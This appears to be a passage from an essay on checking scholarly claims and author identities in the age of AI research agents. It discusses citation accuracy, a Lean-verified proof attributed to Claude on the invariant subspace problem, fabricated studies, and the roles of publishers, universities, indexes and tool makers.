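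They have a good reason to start there. They cite an evaluation in which 40% to 80% of research agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. At those rates, between 12 and 36 of the citations in a 60-citation report would not support the sentences they are attached to. Even high estimates of paper-mill output suggest that a typical report cites far fewer paper-mill articles than that. An agent searching for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom may pick a paper because it mentions both, even if the paper found that the treatment doesn't work. Checking that paper's authors would not reveal the error.

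The strongest example of a claim that doesn't depend on its author comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't.

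The checking sequence would have established little about this paper, because Anthropic released it on the software site GitHub, not in a journal, and its named author is a language model with no job to confirm. Going by authors' reputations would have been worse. Two specialists, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo, announced the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew it after somebody found a gap, according to the Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a broader class of spaces, posted a paper in 2023 that also gave the opposite answer, and a tool that preferred well-known mathematicians would have chosen his paper over Claude's.

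The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic. Lean can't confirm that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians asked, so a person has to compare the two. The website Go Check Yourself did this in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). It rebuilt the proof in isolation, ran it through three separate checking programs, and traced each definition to make sure the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the statement false, and the proof failed as it should.

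Likewise, someone who has checked the invented mathematician's proofs can use her theorems without knowing whether she exists. Whether she exists may still matter for other reasons. Ychussie's retracted paper overlapped heavily with other people's work, and a stolen theorem can be correct. Checking claims also doesn't help a researcher whose name appears on a paper he didn't write.

Most research can't be checked like a proof. If a paper reports that 31 of 50 patients recovered after a new treatment, a reader can confirm that this is 62%, but not that the patients existed. Even the full data would be limited evidence, because someone could have invented that too. The preprints about the fake eye disease bixonimania also reported 50 participants. An agent could have linked its claim about blue light to the exact sentence in the preprint, and scored well on the measure of whether the evidence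 supports the claim, even though the disease didn't exist.

Surveys have the same problem, although arithmetic can expose some invented results. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 5, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A careful forger will get the arithmetic right, and then a reader can only ask who collected the answers.

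With data like these, the authors and their institutions are part of the evidence, because they saw the patients or sent out the questionnaires, and a journal or a reader can ask them for records. A tool could also check records outside the paper. Elicit can search ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register of clinical trials, so it could compare the hospitals and investigators listed there with those in the paper. A match wouldn't prove that the trial took place as described, and a doctor whose identity is confirmed can still invent data, but it would give a sceptical reader a hospital to contact.

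The authors' identities therefore matter more when the reader can check less of the paper independently. For a proof or a program that anyone can run, a tool should focus on checking the claim. For a trial or a survey, it should also check the authors and look for a second study by an unconnected team. It can still assess the text with the authors' names hidden, as Howell and colleagues recommend for peer review.

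### Who should do the checking?

Publishers should do the most to verify authors, because they can do it once for everybody. A journal can ask authors to sign in, write to their universities and refuse a paper before anyone has cited it. Readers can't easily do any of this, and would have to repeat the work for every review. Many publishers also earn money from the papers they accept. A small journal run by volunteers doesn't, so it would need a cheap shared service for these checks. Tools shouldn't treat its papers as suspicious just because the journal lacks one.

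Universities should confirm their researchers' positions in ORCID. This takes some work, but it would also protect the universities from people who falsely claim to be affiliated with them.

Indexes hold many authors' papers, so they are the best place to compare records. They could flag publication dates years older than the DOI, and recurring names attached to journals that don't exist. They should also pass on who supplied each piece of information. OpenAlex already does this for ORCID iDs by keeping the publisher's version. If an index merges typed-in and confirmed affiliations into the same field, tools that use its data can't distinguish them.

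Tool makers should run the automatic checks on every paper their tools cite and show the results without being asked. Crossref offers its whole retraction dataset as a free download and Covidence refreshes its alerts twice a day, so tool makers can't easily object that checking for retractions would make answers slower and more expensive. Checking authors is harder, but most of the steps are similar lookups. Tool makers should also pay for handling complaints from people whose records they get wrong, since those people never chose to be checked.

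Labenbacher and colleagues point out that researchers are responsible for what they publish, whichever tool they used. This is fair for the few papers an argument depends on, but nobody can be expected to investigate 1,200 authors. A student writing an overview can leave most of them unconfirmed, while a doctor about to change a treatment because of one trial should find out whether the hospital named in the paper ran it.
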